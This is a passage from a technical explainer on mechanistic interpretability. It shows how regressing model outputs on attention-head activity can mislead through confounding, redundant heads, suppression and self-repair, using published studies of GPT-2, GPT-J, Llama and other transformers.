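Raising the head's activity by 1 lowers the score by 0.4, although a researcher who saw only the regression would expect the score to rise by about 1. On a prompt with u = 2 and e = 0, the score is 2.2, and ablating the head raises it to 3.0. An experimenter can detect a head like this by increasing its activity and checking whether the score rises or falls.

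The suppressing heads in Li and colleagues' bracket models are an example of this in small networks. A thoroughly studied example in GPT-2 small is head 7 in layer 10, which *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes. It is one of the heads that lower the logit of the correct name on Mary–John prompts. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head responds to this prediction by attending back to the first "love" and lowering that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. For about 85% of GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten that the head suppresses most.

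This is the same graph as in the toy model. A strong early prediction raises a token's logit, but it also makes the head attend to that token and lower the logit. On prompts where "Mary" is an especially strong candidate, the head should attend to "Mary" more. A regression of the Mary–John score on that attention could easily have a positive slope, even though the head lowers the score. McDougall and colleagues also found that ablating the heads that copy the name removes the suppression, because there is then nothing to suppress.

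An opposing head can also go completely undetected. If the score were y = 0.42u − 0.4h, the positive association through u would exactly cancel the head's negative effect. The slope and R² would both be 0, although raising h by 1 would still lower the score by 0.4.

### What the slopes have in common

| Model | R² | Regression slope | Effect of raising h by 1 | Result of ablating the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
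| Shared cause | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0 | No change |
| Readout | 1 | 1 | 1 | Score stops varying |
| Redundancy | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.1 | Score shrinks by about a tenth |
| Opposition | 0.912 | +1.03 | −0.4 | Score grows by about a third |

One formula gives all four slopes. The score is y = βh + γu, plus terms unrelated to h, where β is the true effect of the head and γ is the effect of u by other routes. The regression slope is then β + γ/1.05. For opposition, this is −0.4 + 1.5/1.05 = +1.03. For redundancy, it is 0.1 + 0.9/1.05 = 0.957, where the 0.9 comes from the other nine heads. The slope equals the true effect only when γ is 0, as it is in the readout model.

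The previous section explained that when a regression uses the heads' own terms in the logit sum, every fitted weight should be close to 1. This check catches the redundancy model, where the head's term is 0.1h and gets a weight of 9.57, and the opposition model, where the term is −0.4h and gets a weight of −2.57. In the shared-cause model, the head has no term to put into the regression. But a readout gets a weight of exactly 1, so it passes. The check can therefore show that a head contributes a certain amount to the answer, but not that the head computed that amount. It also applies only to direct terms, so it can't test attention weights or a head that acts through later layers.

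### More prompts of the same kind

With 500 prompts, the slope in the opposition model would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.00 to 1.06. With 50,000, the interval would narrow to about 1.026 to 1.031. The extra data would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true effect, which is −0.4.

Testing on held-out prompts of the same kind doesn't help either, because the regression predicts those too, with an R² of 0.912. Pearl states more generally that associations can't establish a causal claim, even when they cover the whole population, because every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation can't test. He contrasts this with Bayesian statistics, where a prior belief about a parameter usually matters less as data accumulate. Collecting more observations doesn't reduce the error caused by a wrong causal assumption.

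### Prompts that break the correlation

A researcher can check whether the slope measures the head's effect by finding other prompts, on which something unrelated to u makes the head's activity vary much more. Suppose the variance of e rises from 0.05 to 1 on these prompts. The slope falls from 0.952 to 0.5 in the shared-cause model, from 0.957 to 0.55 in the redundancy model and from 1.03 to 0.35 in the opposition model. The head's effect on the score does not change in any of the models, so the slope cannot have been measuring it. If the researcher can hold u constant and let only e vary, the slopes become 0, 0.1 and −0.4 respectively, which are the true effects.

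*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) turns this idea into a statistical method. The relation between a response and its full set of causes should be the same in every setting, even when the causes vary in new ways. If the fitted relation changes between settings, the predictors are not the full set of causes. Li and colleagues used new bracket strings for a similar purpose, to separate two rules that had agreed on every training string.

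The right prompts are hard to find. To break a correlation deliberately, a researcher needs some idea of what u is. The new prompts must also not affect the score except through the head. Moving "Mary" further back in the sentence might change a head's attention, but it might also change the score in other ways, which would make the slope misleading again.

If the researcher records only h and y, no choice of prompts can distinguish a head that computes the answer from one that copies it. On "3 + 5", "2 + 6" and "4 + 4", both heads give 8. To tell them apart, the researcher needs evidence about the head's input.

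### Controlling for the confounder

A regression can account for a shared cause, which statisticians call a confounder, by including it as a variable. If the researcher has recorded u exactly, a regression on both h and u gives the head's correct weight, which is 0 in the shared-cause model and −0.4 in the opposition model. This works only if the researcher has measured u well and h sometimes varies when u does not.

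Controlling for u works only if u is measured very accurately. Suppose the researcher controls for an imperfect measure of u, such as a probe's output, and 80% of that measure's variance comes from u. The head is a better measure, since 95% of its variance comes from u, so it still serves as a stand-in for u in the regression. In the shared-cause model, the head's weight falls only to 0.8, although its true effect is 0. In the opposition model, the weight is +0.8, although the true effect is negative. The weight would turn negative only if more than 98% of the control's variance came from u.

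Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) give an everyday version in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, reduced the correlation only to 0.33, while controlling for the actual temperature reduced it to −0.02. In 10,000 repetitions, the control based on ratings left a statistically significant but spurious link 92% of the time. Such errors were more common in larger samples, which make the leftover association easier to detect.

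The best case for statistical control in language models comes from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Its method, CircuitLasso, regresses each component on the components that come before it, rather than regressing the output on a few heads. It uses the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and treats the non-zero weights as connections. On a benchmark of 16 synthetic tasks with known circuits, plus the Mary–John task, it recovered the connections about as accurately as leading intervention-based methods, with much less computation.

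This improves on a five-head regression. The order of the layers rules out backward arrows, and the model includes many possible confounders because they are earlier components. In the readout example, this approach could find that s depends on a and b and that the head depends only on s, which a regression of y on h misses.

But Yin and colleagues claim less for the method than its benchmark results might suggest. They say that it looks for which components depend on which, not the size of each causal effect, and that the assumption of no missing common causes holds only approximately in a transformer. A method can therefore find the right connections and still estimate the wrong weights. In the opposition model, an arrow does run from h to y, and a method that reports it is marked correct whether it estimates the effect as +1.03 or −0.4, even though someone deciding which heads to suppress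 needs to know the sign.

*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) suggests a way to control for a hidden confounder without measuring it, when many possible causes share it. A researcher models how the causes vary together, uses that model to infer a substitute for the confounder, and controls for the substitute. This sounds promising for attention heads, because averaging ten noisy copies of the confounder u gives a very good estimate of it.

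A small example shows why that isn't enough. Ten heads each equal u plus independent noise, as before, but now y = u, so none of them affects the score. The best regression on all ten gives each head a weight of 20/201, or about 0.0995, and leaves a residual variance of 1/201. In a second model, each head does add 0.0995 times its activity to the score, and the rest of the score is unrelated noise with a variance of 1/201. The heads and the score have the same joint distribution in both models, so no statistical procedure can tell the models apart from recordings of the heads and the score, however many prompts it uses. Ablating all ten heads would leave the score unchanged in the first model and remove more than 99% of its variance in the second. Joshi and colleagues make the same point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to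 a nearby magnet.

In *Comment: Reflections on the Deconfounder*, a reply to Wang and Blei, D'Amour (2019) explains why, in general, the causes cannot serve both as measurements of the confounder and as the treatments whose effects the researcher wants to know. The data fit many different sets of effects if the causes measure the confounder imperfectly. If they measure it perfectly, the causes never change while the confounder stays the same, so the data contain no information about what would happen if they did. *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (2019) also rejects the central premise that a variable which accounts for the correlations among the causes thereby controls for what confounds them. D'Amour sees a narrower use for the method, which could help identify the questions that observational data can answer, given suitable extra measurements and assumptions.

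In a transformer, the second half of D'Amour's dilemma is hard to avoid. A head's output is an exact function of the residual stream it takes as input, so controlling for that entire input accounts for every upstream confounder but also leaves the head with no variation of its own. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes the same problem in research on how features of a text affect its readers. Controlling for a complete representation of the text also fixes the feature under study, so researchers can no longer estimate its effect from the data. A linear control would leave some variation in the head, because attention is nonlinear, but it could also leave nonlinear confounding.

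Intervention supplies the missing variation by giving the head values that its input would not have produced, but it also needs assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching: the chosen components cover all the causal routes, patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the score reflects the property of interest. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating such assumptions, though they picked the papers by hand and do not present this as an estimate for the field.

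The intervention also has to act only on the intended head. A common ablation method zeroes one head's share of the channels in the attention layer's output. By that stage, the layer has already mixed its heads together, so the zeroed channels contain a little of each. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this method with zeroing the head before the mixing, using a copying task and a model with 144 heads. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and no head ranked in the top five under both methods.

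## Heads that carry a sum computed elsewhere

In the readout model above, a head copied a finished sum and predicted the output perfectly. Something similar seems to happen in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open model from 2021. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) traces how GPT-J answers prompts such as "23+45=", using all 10,000 problems in which both numbers are from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of them correctly. Each number and each answer is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step.

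### Numbers on a helix

After GPT-J's first layer, the vector at a number's token changes with the number in two ways. It drifts steadily in one direction as the number grows, and it also repeats, most strongly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The repetition makes sense in base ten, since a period of 10 follows the last digit and a period of 2 separates odd from even. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns, and added a period of 100, in one formula:

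helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) is a list of nine values, and C is a matrix that turns them into a vector in the residual stream. The researchers found C by linear regression. With a single period, the points for 0, 1, 2 and so on would form an ordinary helix, winding around a circle while moving along a line. Here there are four periods, so four circles share the same line.

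They then checked that GPT-J uses this structure. In a prompt with the wrong first number, they replaced the vector at that number's token with the fitted helix for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. At the best layer, the real vector for the right number raised it by 8.34 and the fitted helix by 7.21. A nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

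### A fit in the opposite direction

GPT-J gives its answer at the last token, where the quantities a, b and a+b matter. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled each head's output there as helix(a, b, a+b), the sum of three helices, one for each quantity.

This regression predicts the head from the numbers, whereas those in earlier sections predict the output from the heads. A good fit in either direction does not show where the head's information came from. A head could match helix(a, b, a+b) because it computed the sum, because it copied it, or because it carries only a and b, which are also in the formula.

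The outputs of all 448 heads in GPT-J fitted the formula well. Kantamneni and Tegmark judged this by how much of a head's causal effect remained when the fitted output replaced the real one, not by R². But patching just 17 heads together had 80% of the effect of patching all 448, and patching 20 had 83.9%. Nobody could have identified those 20 from the quality of the fit. The others could be expected to fit too, because any head that attends to a number token takes its content from a vector that already contains the helix. The measure is also easy to satisfy for a head with almost no effect, because the fit has little to reproduce.

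Predicting the output from the heads can also mislead when the task is addition. Suppose one head carries only the value of a, another carries only b, and a researcher regresses the numerical answer on both. The fit will be perfect, with a weight of 1 on each head, even though neither head carries the sum, because the regression itself adds the two values.

### Sorting the influential heads

Kantamneni and Tegmark used path patching to find out what the 20 influential heads do. Ordinary activation patching measures a component's total effect, because the change spreads through everything downstream. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen destination and keeps the inputs to every other component as they were. Patching the path to the logits measures the component's direct effect, while patching the path to another head measures how much that head depends on the component.

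They gave each head two scores, with DE and TE standing for direct and total effect:

operand score = (1 − DE/TE) × (effect kept by helix(a, b)) / (effect kept by helix(a, b, a+b))

sum score = (DE/TE) × (effect kept by helix(a+b)) / (effect kept by helix(a, b, a+b))

A head scores highly as an operand head if it acts mainly through later components and the helices for a and b account for its effect. It scores highly as a sum head if it acts directly on the logits and the helix for a+b is enough to account for its effect. The four heads for which neither description was the best fit formed the mixed group.

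| Group | Number of heads | Layers | Attends mainly to | Main destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operand heads | 11 | 9–14, with two in 16 and 18 | a and b | Later MLPs |
| Mixed heads | 4 | 15–18 | a, b and the last token | Later MLPs |
| Sum heads | 5 | 24–26, with one in 19 | The last token | Logits |

The sorting is approximate. When the researchers replaced the 20 heads' outputs with the helices for their groups, and let the sum heads affect only the logits, they preserved almost 80% of the heads' combined effect. Without a mixed group, they preserved 70%.

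Path patching into the heads showed that head 10 in layer 24, a sum head, depended mainly on earlier MLPs for its content. Head 10 in layer 18, a mixed head, depended on both earlier MLPs and operand heads.

A regression on direct terms would probably select the five sum heads, because they write the answer into the logits. It would also give them weights near 1 if the other terms in the logits were unrelated to theirs. On this account, though, the heads receive the sum from MLPs.

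### Adding 23 and 45

In the proposed sequence, GPT-J first represents each number as a helix at its own token, "23" or "45". Operand heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for 68. MLPs 19 to 27 and the sum heads then convert that helix into a high logit for "68".

The circle with period 10 shows why copying the two numbers to the same place isn't enough to add them. On that circle, 23 is three tenths of the way round, at 108°, and 45 is halfway round, at 180°. The angles add up to 288°, which is the correct angle for their sum, 68, and for any other number ending in 8. But a head that attends to both tokens with fixed weights can only add their vectors, and adding vectors doesn't add their angles. The vectors for 23 and 45 are (−0.31, 0.95) and (−1, 0), which add up to (−1.31, 0.95), whereas the point for 68 is (0.31,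 −0.95).

To get the right point, the model needs something equivalent to

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and the matching formula for the sine. Both formulas multiply a quantity that depends on 23 by one that depends on 45. An MLP can approximate such products because it is nonlinear.

The linear part of the helix is an exception. Adding the vectors for 23 and 45 adds their linear terms, which gives the linear term for 68, so heads that bring the two numbers together have already done this part of the addition. But the linear part alone is too imprecise to be much use. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997 and tried to add numbers by their positions along it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Across the numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997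 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is enough to turn 68 into 67 or 70.

So MLPs 14 to 18 perform the addition. Their outputs match helix(a+b) more closely with each layer, and act mostly through later components. From layer 19 onwards, more of the MLPs' effect goes straight to the logits. The researchers also modelled the input signal to each of 4,587 important MLP neurons. These signals depended mostly on a and b in the earlier MLPs, and mostly on a+b in the later ones. The sum was therefore mostly missing from the earlier MLPs' inputs but present in their outputs, which is required to claim that they compute it.

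Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses trigonometric identities like the one above, but they could not isolate that step. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that separate groups of MLP neurons produce different digits of the answer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises work in which neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range, and their combined responses give the answer. These accounts differ on how models add, but all of them place the addition mainly in MLPs.

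### Moving the numbers is part of the procedure

The heads still matter, because an MLP works on one position at a time and cannot add 23 and 45 until attention has brought both numbers to the same position.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, measured how much this step matters in Llama-3-8B. They stopped the last token from attending to any earlier token except the marker that starts the text, in one layer at a time. This greatly reduced accuracy on every arithmetic task in layer 15, and affected all but two tasks in layer 16. They also built a reduced version of the model in which information could reach the last token only through those two layers, which have 64 heads between them. For sums of three numbers, they could remove all but five of the heads and still get 95.5% of answers right. Removing three more reduced accuracy to 8.5%. Of those five heads, three each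 attended to a different one of the numbers being added.

Mamidanna and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the model's output matrix to see which token it favoured. Only two heads, 26.3 (layer 26, head 3) and 28.18, consistently favoured the right answer, which had already appeared in earlier MLPs. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) analyses an arithmetic circuit in which the late heads with the same two labels also rank highest on this kind of measure. Removing either one left accuracy at 100%. A search for heads that predict the answer would rank these two above the heads that deliver the numbers.

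In some tasks, moving the right information is itself difficult. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small two-layer transformer on prompts that assign numbers to letters and then ask for a sum, such as f + 19 where f is 17, with sums wrapping around at 59. The last MLP does the adding. Probes could recover the answer only after that MLP. Given only the sum of the two vectors that the second-layer head produces for the numbers, the MLP gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs.

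The head, however, has to find the number assigned to each letter. No training prompt had the letter b as the second item in the sum, and for a long stretch of training the model failed completely on test prompts that did. The model had learned to add much earlier, but its attention was not reaching the number assigned to b. Accuracy rose once the attention improved. In this model the head looks up the numbers and the MLP adds them, and the model needs both to answer the prompt.

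### Could the heads be adding too?

Attention can do more than copy, because a head multiplies its values by weights that also depend on the tokens. Its output can therefore contain the kind of products that addition on a circle requires. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier work on toy transformers whose attention layers take part in this kind of modular addition.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, argue that attention does much the same in a GPT-2-XL model they fine-tuned to 99.7% accuracy on addition. They split the output of each attention layer and MLP into short-period components, which help determine the last digit, and long-period components, which give the answer's rough size. They then removed one kind at a time.

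| Components removed | Accuracy after removal from attention | Accuracy after removal from MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Short-period | 78.4% | 98.1% |
| Long-period | 99.1% | 35.9% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention layers mainly perform the modular part of the addition and that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer. The experiment shows that the model relies on the short-period components of the attention layers' outputs. But attention layers that copied the last digit from earlier MLPs would give the same result, and GPT-J's sum heads would probably give a similar one. Removing the short-period components from both kinds of layer reduced accuracy to 27.1%, so the MLPs must also contribute to the last digit.

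In GPT-J, the role of the four mixed heads is uncertain. They receive a and b from operand heads, receive further content from MLPs, and write out all three helices. They are in layers 15 to 18, among the MLPs that form the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that these heads may help to create the sum. They may instead copy a partly finished sum from one MLP to the next.

### Was the sum already in the input?

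Path patching cannot show whether these heads compute the sum or carry one computed elsewhere. To measure whether patching restores the right answer, a researcher needs two problems with different answers, which must differ in at least one operand. The patch therefore changes the sum and an operand together, whereas the readout test in the previous section requires changing them separately.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on a whole token position instead of a single head. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August, to find out whether the model computes the answer at the last token or copies it there from another position. For questions about weekdays, they took the activations at the last token in layer 15 from "two days after Monday" and put them into "five days after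 Thursday". In 81% of such tests, the model's answer combined the offset from the first question with the day from the second, which here gives Saturday, two days after Thursday. So at layer 15 the last token held the offset but not yet the answer.

They then looked for the layer where the answer first appears. For each variable, they trained a procedure to find a small part of the residual stream, at most 16 dimensions out of 4,096, that they could replace to change only that variable, and they tested it on new pairs of prompts. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace the starting month and the offset separately, with 93% and 98% success. Just after that MLP, success with the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could replace the resulting month with 85% success.

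For ordinary addition, Feucht and colleagues could replace the sum after the MLP with 97% success, but could replace the two numbers before it with only 62% and 64% success. They take this to mean that the two numbers were already partly combined by then. Earlier attention layers or MLPs may therefore have begun the addition, so this result is less clear than the one for months.

Setting 28 of that MLP's neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all its other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two signals. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one signal mainly from the starting point and the other from the offset. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this helps the model combine the two inputs, and multiplying them would give the kind of product that the trigonometric formula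 needs.

The month questions also show that a correct sum can fail to predict the output. Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the researchers copied its internal result into an ordinary addition prompt. In 63% of these tests the model then gave the correct sum (30 in this example), so the error had come from converting the sum to a month. A regression on the model's answers would favour components that follow the mistaken conversion over the neurons that added correctly.

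The same method could settle what GPT-J's mixed heads do. A researcher could try to replace the sum in the input to one of these heads while leaving 23 and 45 in place. If the sum in the head's output changed to match, the head would be copying it. If the sum could not be found or replaced in the input, but appeared in the output and changed correctly whenever the researcher changed 23 or 45 in the input, the head would be doing some of the addition.

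## When many heads carry the same signal

Nearly all of GPT-J's heads fitted the same helix formula, but about 20 of them accounted for most of the effect on the answer, so a good fit did not identify the heads that mattered most. A similar problem arises when a regression predicts the output from the heads. If many heads carry the same signal, a handful is enough to predict the output, and a different handful may predict it almost as well.

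### How a regression picks one of two near-copies

Suppose a score is y = u + 0.3v, where u and v are unrelated signals with mean 0 and variance 1. Heads A and B both carry u, each with its own noise of variance 0.05, and head C carries v exactly. The correlation with the score is about 0.93 for each of A and B, and 0.29 for C.

Greedy selection adds heads one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. It starts with A or B, whichever happens to correlate slightly better with the score in this sample. If it starts with A, the part of the score that A leaves unexplained has a correlation of 0.81 with C but only 0.13 with B, because A has already accounted for most of what B could add. It therefore adds C next, which gives a two-head regression with an R² of 0.96. B and C would have fit equally well, and greedy selection would pick them instead on about half of all new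 samples.

The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. If A and B were exact copies, giving all the weight to A, giving it all to B or splitting it evenly would produce the same predictions and the same penalty. If they are near-copies, chance differences in the sample determine which one gets the weight. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that the lasso tends to choose only one of a group of highly correlated variables, and describes the choice as random. A ridge penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, spreads the weight over the copies, since 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². So from the same recordings, one researcher could report one head and another could report two, only because they used different penalties.

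Stability selection does not solve this problem. It reruns the lasso on many random subsamples and keeps the variables it selects most often, but the lasso may select one near-copy in some subsamples and the other in the rest. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) cites a proof for a case like the one above, with two highly correlated variables of equal relevance and a less important third. As the sample grows, the lasso selects each of the correlated pair about half the time and the third variable nearly always. Head C would then look like the most dependable predictor, although A or B alone accounts for 87% of the variance in the score and C for only 8%.

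The lasso might also make a more serious error and select head B over head A even though nothing B writes affects the score. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) points out that the lasso may be unable to distinguish a relevant variable from an irrelevant one that correlates highly with it. Researchers can check whether other heads could replace the selected ones by removing the selected heads from the candidates and fitting again. If R² hardly falls, other heads would have fit about as well.

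### Searching hundreds of heads

A large search can also produce a high R² by chance. There are about 481 million ways to choose five of GPT-2's 144 heads. Suppose that each of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads supplied one random number per prompt, unrelated to the score. With 100 prompts, the five heads that correlated best with the score would still have a combined R² of roughly 0.35 on those prompts. Cross-validating just the regression weights would lower this only to roughly 0.25, because the held-out prompts were also used to choose the heads. On new prompts, the R² would be about zero.

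Nested cross-validation prevents this leak. An outer loop sets aside one block of prompts, and an inner loop chooses the heads, the penalty and the weights using only the rest. The researcher then scores the finished regression on the block set aside, and repeats the procedure until every block has been used for scoring. Each round produces its own list of heads, so the researcher can also see how much the lists differ.

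Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used nested cross-validation on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The task was to predict which genes respond when experimenters silence another gene. The search covered 18 layers and selected layer 15 in all five outer folds. Attention in that layer predicted the responses better than simple correlations between genes did, by 0.040 in held-out AUROC. But the simple correlations did better in experiments that activated genes instead of silencing them. So nested cross-validation guards against chance results from the search, but the result may still not hold for a different kind of data.

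Even a properly held-out R² does little to distinguish the chosen heads if most other sets would match it. To check this, a researcher can draw many random sets of five heads from the same layers and fit the same regression to each. If the random sets average 0.85, the chosen set's 0.9 is much less impressive than if they average 0.2. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) gives the general rule that the baseline must lack the property in question. Shuffling the scores is also useful, but it tests whether the regression can fit noise, not whether the chosen heads predict the scores better than other heads do.

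### How similar are the heads in a trained model?

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well heads predict one another in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The main analysis recorded each head's query, key and value vectors on about 30,000 tokens of ordinary text, then used linear regression to predict one head's vectors from those of other heads in the same or earlier layers.

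With a single reference head, the median R² was between 0.50 and 0.57 in the trained model, depending on the analysis, and the average was under 0.05 in an untrained copy of Llama-3.1 8B. With the five best reference heads, the mean R² for keys was about 0.76, but this is not directly comparable to the untrained result, which uses only one head.

Five heads should also do better than one in an untrained model. In Llama, a head computes each 128-number key from a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. If the stream varied equally in every direction, one unrelated head would predict about 128/4,096, or 3%, of the variance in another's keys, and five would predict about 16%. A fairer comparison is therefore 0.76 against about 0.16. The difference is still large, so training must produce most of the similarity.

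But this result is about keys, which help determine where a head attends, whereas the head's output is built from values. Across saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, key projections within a layer shared more and more dimensions as training went on, while value projections stayed nearly orthogonal, so two heads may attend to the same positions but copy different information from them.

The study also replaced half of the heads' keys in Llama with predictions from other heads, which lowered average accuracy on mathematics problems from 36.8% to 34.8%. Doing the same with values lowered it to 32.5%.

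Heads with orthogonal value projections can still have correlated outputs. If two heads take in a name through different sets of dimensions, both outputs will change whenever the name does, and the heads' contributions to the Mary–John score may rise and fall together. The similarity between keys therefore suggests that a regression on head outputs may include near-copies, but it does not show how many. A direct test would regress each head's term in the logit sum on the other heads' terms, using the same prompts as the original regression.

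### Removing the heads that predict best

Kendiukhov also compared prediction with ablation. He ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known regulatory links between genes, then removed some of the heads and scored the model's attention again on the gene-silencing task.

| Heads removed | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Best 5 | 0.704 |
| Best 20 | 0.703 |
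| Best 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |

The differences are small, but only the loss from removing random heads was statistically significant. Removing the best-scoring heads still changed the model's raw outputs 23 times as much as removing random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the relevant signal is spread across the network.

Part of this result may come from the experiment's design. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score for attention in layer 13, and removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs of layers 13 to 15, left it at exactly 0.704. This would happen if every score came from layer 13's attention, which later components can't affect. The regulatory signal is strongest in late layers, so many of the best-scoring heads probably came too late to affect the score, whereas a random set would include many early heads.

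Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. They used their model, AION-1, to estimate redshift, an indicator of distance, from images of galaxies and measurements of their brightness. Images improved the estimates mainly through the model's first layer, which has 12 heads. For each head, the researchers fitted linear probes that predicted properties of the galaxy from the head's output.

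Head 1 was the best predictor of redshift, with an R² of 0.697 against 0.594 for the next best head. It was also the best predictor of how spread out a galaxy is, with an R² of 0.767 against 0.643. Yet setting its output to zero changed the R² of the redshift estimates by less than 0.002 for both compact and extended galaxies.

The model uses a galaxy's spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the R² of the estimates fell from 0.931 to 0.556. But every head in the layer carries some of this information. A probe on all 12 heads predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.891. Leaving out Head 1 lowered this to 0.771, but leaving out any other single head lowered it by at most 0.006, even though a probe on that head alone had an R² of at least 0.448.

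Head 3 mattered most to the redshift estimates, although it ranked only in the middle as a predictor of redshift and last for spatial extent. Removing it lowered the R² of the estimates by 0.052, while removing any other head in the layer lowered it by no more than 0.003. With the other 11 heads fixed at their average outputs, Head 3 alone kept the R² at 0.928. A search for the best predictors would have chosen Head 1 and could easily have missed Head 3.

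Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tracked attention heads through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models. They studied how the models separate the meanings of words like "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured performance by how well distances between the model's vectors for the word predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses were. Some heads' attention from "lamb" to the word before it increased as performance rose. Changes in a head's attention accounted for as much as 77% of the variance in performance over training. But each observation is a training checkpoint, so anything that develops along with performance would also correlate with it.

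At each checkpoint, Rivière and Trott disabled the attention of selected heads and compared the damage with the damage from disabling other heads in the same layers. In the smallest model, which has 24 heads, the selected heads continued to matter throughout training. Disabling them removed about 21 percentage points more of the intact model's performance than disabling the comparison heads.

The results differed in a model with 384 heads. When the researchers took the word's vector from earlier layers, ablating the six selected heads did slightly more damage than ablating the comparison heads. When they took it from the final layers, ablating the selected heads did more damage only at training step 1,000, when performance was first rising sharply. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's heads overlap in function. Alternatively, the selected heads may have stopped contributing,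 and ablating them alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The Mary–John prompts provide an early example of heads compensating for the removal of others. Three heads in GPT-2, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now wrote the name. They labelled the eight most influential of these "backup name movers". They suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards it for working without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that other attention layers compensated for an ablated one even in models trained without dropout.

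On the Mary–John prompts, the compensation has at least two sources. The suppressing heads, as described earlier, have less to suppress. The backup heads, according to McDougall and colleagues, also attend more to the correct name once the name movers are gone.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the term it adds to the correct token's logit. They define self-repair as the change in that logit when the head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost contribution, so that ablating a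 helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation and needs no response from any other head or MLP. Ablating a head often makes the final residual stream smaller, so the normalisation scales up what remains. If everything that remains becomes 2% larger, a logit of 10 rises by 0.2, which offsets about two fifths of the loss from ablating a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets an average of 30% of a head's direct effect.

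Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on after an ablation or were already active. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by varying the strength of a component's signal in steps, from normal through zero to fully reversed. Most of the later components they tested responded roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switched on would have stayed flat until the signal fell below some level and then risen. Many of these components already worked against the signal in the intact model and did so less as it weakened, which would look like repair in an ablation study.

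Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiments on a single true-or-false task in four models. On the Mary–John prompts, seven of the ten heads they could test responded in proportion. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-2's backup heads as dormant, but its measurements also look more like a gradual response. The eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 to the Mary–John score in the intact model. Their contribution grew as the researchers removed more name movers, and reached 1.68 when all three were gone.

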